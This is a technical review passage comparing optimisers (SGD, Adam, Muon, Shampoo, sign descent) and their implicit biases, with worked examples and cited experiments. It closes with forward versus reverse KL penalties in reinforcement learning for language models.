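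Under sign descent, the order in which a model learns features depends on how it represents words as vectors. If each word has its own coordinate, the model learns subjects and relations in about the same time. With other perpendicular vectors, it may learn relations much earlier than subjects, or learn subjects first. Rotating the vectors does not change the order under gradient descent or spectral descent. A result for sign descent may therefore not hold for other word vectors. The same caution applies to Adam, for which sign descent is only a stand-in.

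These results are compatible with the failures on routing and counting. Li and colleagues test recall of facts drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and they note that Dragutinović and colleagues test generalisation to new pairings or reliance on misleading cues. A model can't infer the capital of Japan from the capital of France, so it has to store each such fact separately. But in the routing task, storing each pairing separately prevents the network from handling new ones.

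### Whether simplicity bias is good or bad

Earlier work mostly treated simplicity bias as a weakness when a dataset contains misleading cues. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues trained networks on data where a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Randomising the complex features left the networks' performance perfect, while randomising the simple one reduced it to about the level of guessing. The networks had ignored the complex features completely, so they would fail as soon as a misleading simple feature stopped predicting the label.

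The digit-and-pixel test shows why this argument doesn't settle whether gradient descent's bias is harmful. A person would call the pixel the simpler cue, but when the pixel is faint, gradient descent learns the digit first because the digit is stronger. In the linear network, gradient descent learns features in order of strength, which depends on a feature's variance and frequency as well as its relation to the label. A misleading cue can be strong or weak, so learning strong features first can make a model either more or less dependent on it.

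Vasudeva and colleagues tested a case where 99% of the training examples contained a dominant misleading cue. Dragutinović and colleagues report that all the optimisers eventually learned this task perfectly and that Muon learned it fastest. They accept that Muon learns features more evenly, but reject the general conclusion that this makes it generalise better. In their own results, SGD does better than Muon when the dominant feature should determine the answer, which supports their objection.

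As with natural gradient descent, choosing an optimiser for how it generalises therefore requires some knowledge of the data. A weak component could be a rare fact, a misleading cue or noise, and a developer can't tell which from its strength alone.

Changing the optimiser also removes only part of a network's simplicity bias. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) distinguishes bias caused by training from bias built into the architecture, which arises because many more parameter settings produce simple functions than complex ones. It describes how Valle-Perez and colleagues estimated how often random parameters that fit the training data would produce each function. These estimates correlated well with how often SGD found each function. An optimiser that learns all features at one rate may therefore still tend towards simple functions.

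For large language models, the usual alternative to Muon is AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. Dragutinović and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to train with SGD at large scale without serious instabilities. AdamW also failed their counting test, but they cite a 2026 result by Liu, Wang and Zhang that GPT-2 models trained and fine-tuned with Muon memorise more than those trained with Adam or SGD. More memorisation could help a model recall rare biographies but make it less likely to find a shared rule.

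## Same data and same loss, different learned function

The SGD and Muon versions of the digit-and-pixel network trained on identical images but relied on the two cues to different degrees. The optimiser's geometry could explain this difference, but so could how well the experimenters tuned each optimiser or how far training had progressed when they compared the models.

### What a fair test holds fixed

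In a fair test, both optimisers start from the same weights and train on the same data, ideally in the same order. The experimenters put equal effort into tuning each optimiser and compare the models at the same training loss. They also need to know how much two runs of the same optimiser differ, because random starting weights and batches alone lead to somewhat different functions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, show why runs should be compared at equal training loss. They replaced the square root in Adam's denominator with an adjustable power $p$, so that each step is $\eta m/(v+\varepsilon)^p$. Setting $p = 0$ gives something close to SGD with momentum, and $p = 1/2$ something close to Adam. In controlled tasks, matching the loss largely removed the effects of the learning rate, but $p$ still changed how the updates were spread across the parameters.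 If they had compared runs after a fixed number of steps, they could have mistaken the learning rate for a source of bias, when it had mostly changed how far training had got.

Equal tuning is harder to define, because the same setting can affect different optimisers differently. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with several optimisers, all starting from a learning rate of 0.001, and varied the size of the random initial weights. With batches of 128, the networks trained with SGD always classified more than 99.5% of the training images correctly, but their test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest initial weights to 58.6% with the largest. Test accuracy varied by only 4.3 points with Adam and 4.0 with Muon.

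Das and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to the starting weights is a property of the whole training recipe rather than of the optimiser alone. The variation looks like an effect of geometry, and it persisted when training with SGD ran for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300. But the learning rate of 0.001 was low for SGD, and raising it to 0.1 reduced the variation to 8.1 points. A standard recipe that also used momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images removed the variation entirely and reached 94.2% test accuracy. This result supports their conclusion, though it doesn't isolate the cause, because the recipe changes the objective and the data as well as the step size.

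### The dispute over adaptive methods

Researchers have argued about these problems since at least 2017, when Wilson and colleagues published *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*. They claimed that adaptive methods such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step using past gradients, generalise worse than SGD. With the same amount of tuning, SGD did better on new data in every task they tried, even when the adaptive methods reached the same or a lower training loss. They also proved that adaptive methods can generalise arbitrarily badly on some linear problems where gradient descent finds the solution with the largest margin.

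A small linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose there are ten training examples, six with label 1 and four with label −1. The first feature equals the label, and the next two features are always 1. Each example also has private features, which are 1 for that example and 0 for all others. Each positive example has one private feature, and each negative example has five.

Sign descent on the squared error, starting from zero with small steps, gives every weight the same size. When that size reaches $1/4$, the model fits all ten training labels exactly. A new example has private features that were absent from the training data, so only the first three weights contribute to its score. That score is 0.75 for a positive example and 0.25 for a negative one, so the model labels every new example positive. Gradient descent also fits the training labels exactly, but it gives new positive examples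 a score of 0.93 and new negative ones −0.58, so it labels both correctly.

This failure depends on how we write the model. If we replace the first weight by $10u$ and train $u$, the model can still represent the same functions, but sign descent now gives new examples correct scores of 0.92 and −0.62. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about deep networks. Doubling one layer's weights in a ReLU network and halving the next layer's leaves the function unchanged, but it changes the gradients that an adaptive optimiser rescales. A claim about such an optimiser's bias is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the parameterisation.

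Other researchers questioned what Wilson and colleagues had proved. In *Dissecting Adam* (2017), Balles and Hennig pointed out that popular adaptive methods also depend heavily on the signs of the gradients, and that the argument had confused this dependence with adaptivity. The argument doesn't apply to their own adaptive method, M-SVAG, whose first step is the same as gradient descent's. *Minimum weight norm models do not always generalize well for over-parameterized problems* (2018) describes linear problems, with six times as many features as examples, on which a variant of AdaGrad predicts better than gradient descent. Which method predicts better depends on the data, as it does with natural gradient descent.

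The experiments were open to a different criticism. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) observes that some optimisers include others as special cases. SGD with momentum becomes plain SGD when the momentum is zero, so with enough tuning it can't do worse. Adam can also imitate SGD with momentum. If $\varepsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt v$, then

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon} \approx \frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\, m,$$

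which is a momentum step with learning rate $\eta/\varepsilon$. An experimenter who leaves $\varepsilon$ at its tiny default value never tries these settings.

*On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* found that more general optimisers never did worse than their special cases. The rankings changed easily with the tuning procedure but became stable as tuning effort increased. These results weaken the claim that Adam inherently generalises worse than SGD, but they don't show that geometry is unimportant, because Adam with a very large $\varepsilon$ has nearly the same geometry as SGD.

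*How much progress have we made in neural network training?* (2020) argues that comparing optimisers by random searches over settings exaggerates the importance of tuning and makes the optimisers look worse than they are in practice.

### The case for choosing an optimiser by its solutions

Pascanu and colleagues want researchers to design optimisers for the solutions they produce, even when this slows training. They distinguish the functions that a network can represent from those that training can reach. A recurrent network, for example, may be able to represent a function that gradient descent can't find because the gradients vanish. Pascanu and colleagues respond to critics who would rather leave everything to the data by arguing that every training method already has some bias, so researchers should understand and use it.

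Their first example is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task damages performance on earlier ones. They argue that gradient descent moves the parameters more than necessary because it treats each one separately, so it overshoots and then corrects. This would spread each task over more of the network and cause more interference between tasks. A preconditioner with off-diagonal entries, as in Shampoo, accounts for interactions between parameters and should avoid some of this movement.

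To test the idea, they trained networks with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately and ran the experiment with ten random seeds, using the same starting weights for all three optimisers each time. At the end of training, Shampoo had the best average performance over the three tasks. They examined a network with 100 hidden units more closely and found that its hidden-layer outputs had a lower effective rank under Shampoo, meaning they varied in fewer directions.

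In a second test, a two-layer network learned the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, with one pass through each pair's images. After training with Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair. With Shampoo, it lost much of its accuracy on earlier pairs but kept some. Lowering Adam's learning rate didn't eliminate this difference.

These tests control for starting weights and tuning, but not for training loss. In the shuffled-pixel test, Pascanu and colleagues used test error to decide when to stop training on each task, so the runs could differ in how closely they fitted the training data. The researchers also didn't test whether less wasted movement caused the reduced forgetting.

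The low effective rank here was measured on the network's hidden outputs, so it need not conflict with the routing experiment in the previous section, where spectral descent, a close relative of Shampoo, gave a shared layer's weight matrix a high effective rank. Both experiments use very small networks, and Pascanu and colleagues describe their own examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method.

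### Equal errors, different forecasts

Noisy forecasting problems are useful for comparing optimisers because many different functions predict about equally well. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast the next day's volatility (the size of a share's price swings) for companies in the S&P 500. They combined four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each combination, and trained each one 13 times.

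The average squared errors ranged from 57.5% to 59.1% of the variance in the target. A simple linear model did better than all the networks, at 56.7%. Only 7 of the 66 pairs of combinations differed significantly in error. The other 59 pairs may still differ, since noisy runs can hide a difference. A test for equality to within half a percentage point succeeded for 31 pairs.

Cortesi and colleagues then trained every combination from three starting points, which they shared between the optimisers, with the data in the same order throughout. They compared the predictions on 564,795 held-out observations. These are four of the twelve comparisons, in units where the typical forecast error is about 0.627:

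| Network and optimisers | Difference in typical error | Difference in predictions | Difference between runs of one optimiser (the larger of the two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SGD and Adam | 0.00002 | 0.059 | 0.018 |
| Fully connected, Adam and Muon | 0.0015 | 0.055 | 0.007 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network), Adam and Muon | 0.0035 | 0.082 | 0.062 |
| Transformer, Adam and Muon | 0.0003 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

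In eleven of the twelve comparisons, switching optimisers changed the predictions at least 1.3 times as much as restarting either optimiser from different weights. The exception was the comparison between Adam and Muon on the transformer.

The fixed data order probably makes this contrast look stronger, because it removes one source of variation between runs of the same optimiser. In the 13-run experiment, which also reshuffled the data, the difference between SGD and Adam in the fully connected network was only 1.02 times the larger of the differences between runs of the same optimiser, compared with 3.3 times with the fixed order. Only four of the twelve ratios were clearly above 1.

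The experiment also doesn't match weight decay, training length or training loss across optimisers. In the fully connected network, weight decay was 0.01 for Adam and 0.91 for Muon, and the final training losses were 0.439 for SGD, 0.447 for Adam and 0.450 for Muon. Changing the learning rate alone can have a similar effect. When Cortesi and colleagues continued an SGD run for 20 passes at a tenth of its learning rate, its predictions ended 0.055 away from those of a run continued unchanged, almost as large as the difference of 0.059 between SGD and Adam. The study is good evidence that models with equal errors can make different predictions, but weaker evidence that geometry is the reason.

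Such differences can matter in practice. Cortesi and colleagues built portfolios from the shares with the highest predicted volatility. With two of the fully connected networks, the portfolios had almost the same return relative to risk, but one replaced 16.3% of its holdings each day and the other 10.5%. More trading means higher costs. Most of the data in this test had also been used for training, however, and the optimiser that led to the least trading was Muon for the fully connected network but SGD for the LSTM and the convolutional network.

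### Fine-tuning a model with a different optimiser

Two pretrained models with similar scores can also respond differently to further training. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) pretrained two 561-million-parameter language models on about 11 billion tokens, one with Adam and one with Muon, and tuned the runs to reach similar benchmark scores. They then fine-tuned each model on Wikipedia text with Adam and with Muon, trying several learning rates for each.

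They also tried LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a correction:

$$W = W_0 + c\,BA.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices that limit the correction to a low rank, which was 8 in this experiment. The table gives perplexity on held-out text as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning, so lower is better:

| Fine-tuning method | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
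|---|---|---|
| Muon, all weights | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam, all weights | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| Muon, LoRA | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Adam, LoRA | 0.733 | 0.721 |

When all the weights were trainable, each model did better when fine-tuned with the optimiser that had pretrained it. Since this held for both optimisers, one being worse at fine-tuning can't alone explain the result. LoRA narrowed the gap between them, but for the model pretrained with Adam it did so by worsening the results with both optimisers, more with Adam than with Muon.

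LoRA improved Muon's accuracy in a larger test. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, which its developers had pretrained with Adam, on mathematics problems. With all weights trainable, accuracy on new problems was 61.7% with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. With LoRA, both scored about 59.6%. At high ranks, where LoRA resembles ordinary fine-tuning more closely, Muon's results got worse while Adam's kept improving. With all weights trainable, the gap between the optimisers was much smaller for code and almost zero for commonsense reasoning.

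Qu and colleagues think that a mismatched optimiser disrupts what the model learned in pretraining. After the mathematics training, average accuracy on five commonsense tests fell from 63.5% to 56.8% with Adam and to 55.4% with Muon. The model trained with Muon therefore forgot more of the old tasks, as well as learning less of the new one. Muon also changed the direction of the weights 5.6 to 7.4 times as much as Adam on mathematics and code. But there was no Muon-pretrained model of this size to compare with, so it's unclear from these results alone whether the cause was a mismatch or a general weakness of Muon in fine-tuning.

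They trace the mismatch to the optimisers' different norms, and support this with a theorem about a linear model with one training input. Of the solutions that fit perfectly, sign descent starting from zero finds the one whose largest entry is smallest, and exact Muon starting from zero finds the one with the smallest spectral norm. But gradient descent reaches the same solution as Muon here, so the theorem can't distinguish a spectral bias from a Euclidean one. Evidence from trained networks is more relevant. Matrices pretrained with Muon had a higher stable rank, another smoothed count of the directions a matrix uses.

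### Whether a reparameterised model could do the same

The mismatch doesn't prove that the two pretrained models computed different functions, because networks with different weights can compute the same function and still learn differently afterwards. Pascanu and colleagues use the same fact to raise an objection to their own position. If rewriting a model's parameters can reproduce any effect of an optimiser, researchers could keep gradient descent and put the desired bias into the model instead.

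Their test case is power-propagation, a method for training sparse networks that Schwarz and colleagues introduced in *Powerpropagation* (2021). It replaces each weight $\theta$ by

$$\theta = \phi\,|\phi|^{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \alpha > 1,$$

and trains $\phi$ with gradient descent. If $g$ is the slope of the loss in $\theta$, the chain rule gives a slope of $\alpha|\phi|^{\alpha-1} g$ in $\phi$. A small change in $\phi$ then changes $\theta$ by another factor of $\alpha|\phi|^{\alpha-1}$. In the limit of tiny steps, and since $|\phi| = |\theta|^{1/\alpha}$,

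$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\alpha^2 |\phi|^{2\alpha - 2}\, g = -\alpha^2\, |\theta|^{2 - 2/\alpha}\, g.$$

Training the model without reparameterising it follows the same path if each entry of the gradient is multiplied by $|\theta|^\beta$, with $\beta = 2 - 2/\alpha$, and the learning rate is $\alpha^2$ times as large. Pascanu and colleagues propose this preconditioner and call its dynamics identical to those of power-propagation, but they don't derive $\beta$. They mention only the factor in the gradient with respect to $\phi$, which by itself would give half the correct exponent.

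With $\alpha = 2$, a weight of 0.01 moves 100 times more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same gradient, and a weight of exactly zero never moves. Training therefore relies on weights that are already large. For positive weights, these dynamics are also the mirror flow of the entropy potential. In the one-point example, that flow led to a nearly sparse solution from a start near zero but not from $(1, 1)$.

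The equivalence is exact only in the limit of small steps. When $\alpha = 2$, $\theta = 1$ and $g = 1$, a step of size 0.1 on $\phi$ moves $\theta$ to 0.64, while the preconditioned step moves it to 0.60. With a step size of 0.01, the results are 0.9604 and 0.9600.

Weight decay also breaks the equivalence. A penalty on $\phi^2$ is a penalty on $|\theta|^{2/\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 2$ this is the sum of absolute weights, which itself favours sparse solutions, whereas a penalty on $\theta^2$ does not.

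Adam changes the effect too. If we treat it as sign descent, the extra factor in the gradient of $\phi$ does not affect the step, and only the conversion from $\phi$ to $\theta$ slows small weights down. With $\alpha = 2$, the weight of 0.01 is only 10 times slower than the weight of 1. This fits Pascanu and colleagues' report that power-propagation works much less well with unmodified Adam.

They don't dispute the general objection, but it is too strong. For any smooth, invertible change of parameters with derivative matrix $J$, gradient descent on the new parameters moves the old ones in the direction $-JJ^\top g$. Every such change corresponds to a preconditioner, but many optimisers don't correspond to any such change. Sign descent is an example, because $-JJ^\top g$ is linear in the gradient $g$ and the sign descent step is not. For the gradients $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, sign descent moves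 along $-(1, 1)$. A linear rule that did the same would have to move along $(1, 1)$, or not at all, for their difference $(2, -2)$, but sign descent moves along $-(1, -1)$.

Even some ordinary metrics cannot be reproduced with the same number of parameters. One example is $I + ww^\top$, which measures distances along a bowl-shaped surface. Reproducing it would require a flat map that preserves every distance on that surface, and no such map exists because the surface is curved.

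Pascanu and colleagues argue that when developers could change either the architecture or the optimiser, changing the optimiser can be simpler and take less computation. Their optimiser-based version of power-propagation, for example, doesn't need to raise every weight to a power each time the network runs. They add that developers who fine-tune a large pretrained model usually can't redesign its architecture but can still choose the optimiser.

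This is a practical advantage, but developers can also change the parameterisation. They could convert a pretrained model to power-propagation without changing its function by setting each $\phi$ to the value that reproduces the existing weight. LoRA is also a reparameterisation, and it narrowed the gap between Adam and Muon without changing either optimiser. Both approaches start from the pretrained weights, which limit what the new bias can achieve. The preconditioner $|\theta|^\beta$ would keep a pretrained model's small weights small, but it wouldn't by itself shrink the large ones.

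## Forward and reverse KL in the training objective

In the one-point example, adding a penalty on distance from a fixed reference changed which solution was best. Penalties of this kind are common in reinforcement learning for language models, where researchers call the model a policy and write it as $\pi$. The policy samples answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to give answers that scored well. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check each answer and give it a reward of 1 or 0. The usual goal is to maximise

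$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. $D$ is usually reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, but some methods use forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$.

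### The best policy under each penalty

With reverse KL, the reward can go inside the logarithm:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}.$$

Let $Z$ be the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$ over all answers. Dividing by $Z$ gives a probability distribution,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

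and the objective becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z$. The second term doesn't depend on the policy, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

With forward KL, the part of the objective that depends on the policy is $\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) + \beta\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\log\pi(y)$. Let $\Lambda$ be the Lagrange multiplier that makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives $R(y) + \beta\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y) = \Lambda$, so

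$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}.$$

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* that if the reference gives every answer nonzero probability, this solution is unique and $\Lambda$ is greater than the highest reward.

Suppose a question has three possible answers with reference probabilities $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and rewards $(0, 1, 1)$, and $\beta = 0.1$. Under reverse KL, each rewarded answer gains a factor of $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ over the wrong one. The best policy is about $(0.00007, 0.75, 0.25)$. Under forward KL, the probabilities sum to one when

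$$\frac{0.06}{\Lambda} + \frac{0.04}{\Lambda - 1} = 1,$$

which gives $\Lambda \approx 1.042$ and the policy $(0.058, 0.707, 0.236)$. Both policies keep the rewarded answers at 3 to 1, as in the reference. They differ in how much probability remains on the wrong answer, and that depends strongly on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Wrong answer, reverse KL | Wrong answer, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.6% | 36.8% |
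| 0.1 | 0.007% | 5.8% |
| 0.01 | below $10^{-41}$% | 0.6% |

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the wrong answer's share shrinks exponentially under reverse KL but only in proportion to $\beta$ under forward KL. Using the same $\beta$ for both therefore largely compares a weak penalty with a strong one. For this question, reverse KL with $\beta \approx 0.31$ has the same best policy as forward KL with $\beta = 0.1$.

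The example also shows how a penalty in the objective differs from a penalty on each step. The formula for $\pi^*$ is also the formula for one step of exponentiated gradient descent from the reference with step size $1/\beta$. If we replaced the reference with the new policy after every step, the wrong answer's share would fall to about 0.0000003% after the second step and then towards zero. With a fixed reference, it stays at 0.007% however long training continues.

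### What "mode-seeking" and "mode-covering" assume

A mode is a peak in a distribution, such as one common way of solving a problem. Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mode-covering. Both descriptions come from fitting a model that is too simple to match its target.

Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two narrow bell curves, centred at −3 and 3 with standard deviation 0.5, and the model is a single bell curve. Minimising reverse KL puts the model on one of the peaks, because reverse KL heavily penalises the model for placing probability between them. Minimising forward KL matches the target's mean and variance, so the model is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of about 3. It covers both peaks but is most likely to produce values near 0, where the target has almost no probability.

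If the model can represent both peaks, either divergence reaches zero only when the model matches the target. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by fitting a single bell curve and then a model with a separate probability for every outcome. A language model is flexible, but it has to use the same weights for every question, so it may not be able to reach the best policy on all of them. In that case, the direction of the KL could still matter in the way the slogans suggest.

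Another difficulty is that adding a forward-KL penalty isn't the same as minimising forward KL to a good target. The derivation above shows that maximising reward with a reverse-KL penalty is equivalent to minimising reverse KL to $\pi^*$. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that this holds only when the penalty is switched on. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a forward-KL penalty, no fixed target gives an equivalent objective for arbitrary rewards. Minimising forward KL to $\pi^*$ would mean supervised fine-tuning on answers drawn from $\pi^*$. A forward-KL penalty instead trains the model to imitate the reference, including its wrong answers, while also maximising reward.

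Forward KL has one advantage when correct answers are very rare. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, observe that a reverse-KL penalty can never lead to an answer that has zero probability under the reference model. But language models normally give every sequence at least a tiny probability, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer then keeps some probability at the reverse-KL optimum.

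But tiny probabilities matter in practice. If the reference answers correctly once in 100,000 attempts and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy is correct 18% of the time under reverse KL and 90% under forward KL. Training can only move towards either policy after it has sampled a correct answer, and changing the penalty doesn't guarantee that it will sample one.

### Divergences between the two directions

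Forward and reverse KL belong to a larger family, the $f$-divergences. Each one averages a convex function $f$ of the ratio between the two probabilities, with $f(1) = 0$:

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right).$$

The function $f(u) = u\log u$ gives reverse KL, and $f(u) = -\log u$ gives forward KL. A subfamily called the $\alpha$-divergences moves smoothly from one to the other:

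$$f_\alpha(u) = \frac{u^\alpha - \alpha u - (1-\alpha)}{\alpha(\alpha - 1)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ near 0 gives forward KL and $\alpha$ near 1 gives reverse KL. Some papers use the opposite convention, including *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), which introduced these divergences to preference training.

At the best policy under an $f$-divergence penalty, every answer with positive probability satisfies

$$f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right) = \frac{R(y) - \Lambda}{\beta}.$$

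If $f$ is strictly convex, two answers with the same reward must have the same ratio of trained probability to reference probability. So no strictly convex $f$ can make a rare correct answer more common relative to an equally rewarded one. In the three-answer example, $\alpha = 1/2$ leaves 1.9% of the probability on the wrong answer and keeps the two correct answers at 3 to 1.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is symmetric and compares both distributions with their average. As a penalty with $\beta = 0.1$, it leaves less than a billionth of the probability on the wrong answer. JS has an upper limit, so a large enough reward can easily outweigh it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) also argues that reverse KL, forward KL and JS all fail to keep strategies diverse when their rewards differ, and describes JS as extremely vulnerable to large rewards.

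### Experiments that favour forward KL

Researchers usually measure diversity in reasoning models with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Reinforcement learning tends to raise pass@1 but can leave pass@k lower than the original model's for large $k$.

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this loss to reverse KL and proposes a method called DPH-RL. Before training, the initial model answers each question eight times. Training then applies a divergence penalty only to questions that the initial model nearly always gets right, leaving the model free to change its answers to the rest. The forward-KL version uses correct answers that the initial model generated before training, so it in effect adds supervised fine-tuning on those answers.

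They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries in SQL, using questions from a dataset called Bird. They tested it on Bird, on another SQL dataset called Spider, and on mathematics. The comparison without a penalty used GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each answer relative to others sampled for the same question. All figures are percentages:

| Penalty | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
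|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| None (GRPO) | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Forward and reverse KL performed almost equally well on Bird. Forward KL did better on tasks outside the training data, mainly by preserving what the model could already do. The three intermediate $\alpha$-divergences scored steadily higher on Spider as they approached forward KL, but all three had lower pass@16 on Bird than either forward or reverse KL.

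The penalty weight also differed, at 0.01 for the reverse-KL run and 0.2 for the JS run in the table. The reverse-KL weight was kept low because with weights above 0.02 the model learned no better than without a penalty. With a weight of 0.01, JS scored 68.1 on Bird and 80.8 on Spider at pass@16, no better overall than reverse KL. Applying the JS penalty to every question raised these scores to 76.6 and 90.3, but single-answer accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4. The share of the training data that carried the penalty therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between JS and reverse KL.

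Forward KL in DPH-RL also uses different training data from an ordinary reverse-KL penalty, which averages over the current model's answers. One check suggests that this difference in data isn't the whole explanation. Li and colleagues computed JS divergence using only the initial model's answers, then using new answers from the current model as well. The results were similar, at 72.4 and 71.9 on Bird and 84.1 and 86.7 on Spider.

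Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, control the data source better, because all versions of their method, $\alpha$-DPG, sample from the current model. They start from an explicit target instead of adding a penalty to the reward. The target $p$ is the original model with its incorrect answers removed and the rest rescaled. In the three-answer example, $p$ would be $(0, 0.75, 0.25)$. The reverse-KL optimum also approaches $p$ as $\beta$ goes to zero.

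Up to a constant factor, each sampled answer receives the training signal

$$\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1.$$

Suppose the current model gives one correct answer a quarter of its target probability and another four times its target. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the first answer's signal exceeds a wrong answer's by 2.83, and the second's exceeds it by only 0.35. With $\alpha = 0.999$, both exceed it by almost exactly 1. Near the reverse-KL end, the method therefore rewards all correct answers about equally and does little to raise those that are below their target probability.

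Kruszewski and colleagues tested this on proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They trained a 7-billion-parameter prover on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. The model trained with $\alpha = 0.25$ had the highest pass@256 of all the methods they compared, while models trained with $\alpha$ of 0.995 and above matched standard reinforcement learning at pass@1. They capped the training signal to keep training stable at low $\alpha$, so those runs didn't follow the divergence exactly. They acknowledge that they tested only one kind of task and one base model.

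Deng and colleagues obtained more mixed results with a forward-KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards varied answers. They trained Qwen2.5 models and measured pass@1024 on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. With the 7-billion-parameter model, forward KL scored higher than reverse KL on the 2025 problems (0.80 against 0.66) but lower on the 2024 problems (0.69 against 0.74). The 2024 gap is less than two problems, since each year has only 30. Another version, which also changed the reference according to the rewards, scored higher than reverse KL in both years with the 7-billion-parameter model, but lower on the 2024 problems with the smaller model.

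### Experiments that favour reverse KL

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found the opposite ranking on mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Their method charges each token (a word or part of a word) for the divergence that follows it as well as its own, because an early choice affects everything the model writes later. These are the pass@16 scores, in per cent, for one way of estimating the two divergences:

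| Test | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.6 | 84.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 22.3 | 32.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 | 79.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 53.1 | 58.6 |
| MinervaMath | 46.4 | 48.0 |

Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL kept the model's outputs more random than was useful. The three-answer example supports this, since forward KL leaves far more probability on the wrong answer. Small chances of error can also add up over a long solution. If each of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of introducing a mistake, 63% of solutions contain at least one. DPH-RL limits this problem by applying its penalty only to questions the original model had nearly mastered and keeping only correct answers to them.

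The two methods also estimate forward KL from different samples. DPH-RL uses the initial model's answers, whereas Yao and colleagues use the current model's. If training cuts an answer's probability from 10% to 0.01%, the answer still appears in about one in ten of the initial model's samples, but in only about one in 10,000 of the current model's. A run that samples only from the current model will therefore rarely detect such losses, which forward KL is supposed to prevent.

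The ranking may also depend on details of the calculation. Yao and colleagues subtracted a baseline, an estimate of the average penalty, from each token's future penalty. This reduced reverse KL's score on MATH500 from 84.8 to 68.3, below the 75.2 that forward KL scored with the same change. On this test, the baseline affected the score more than the direction of the KL did.

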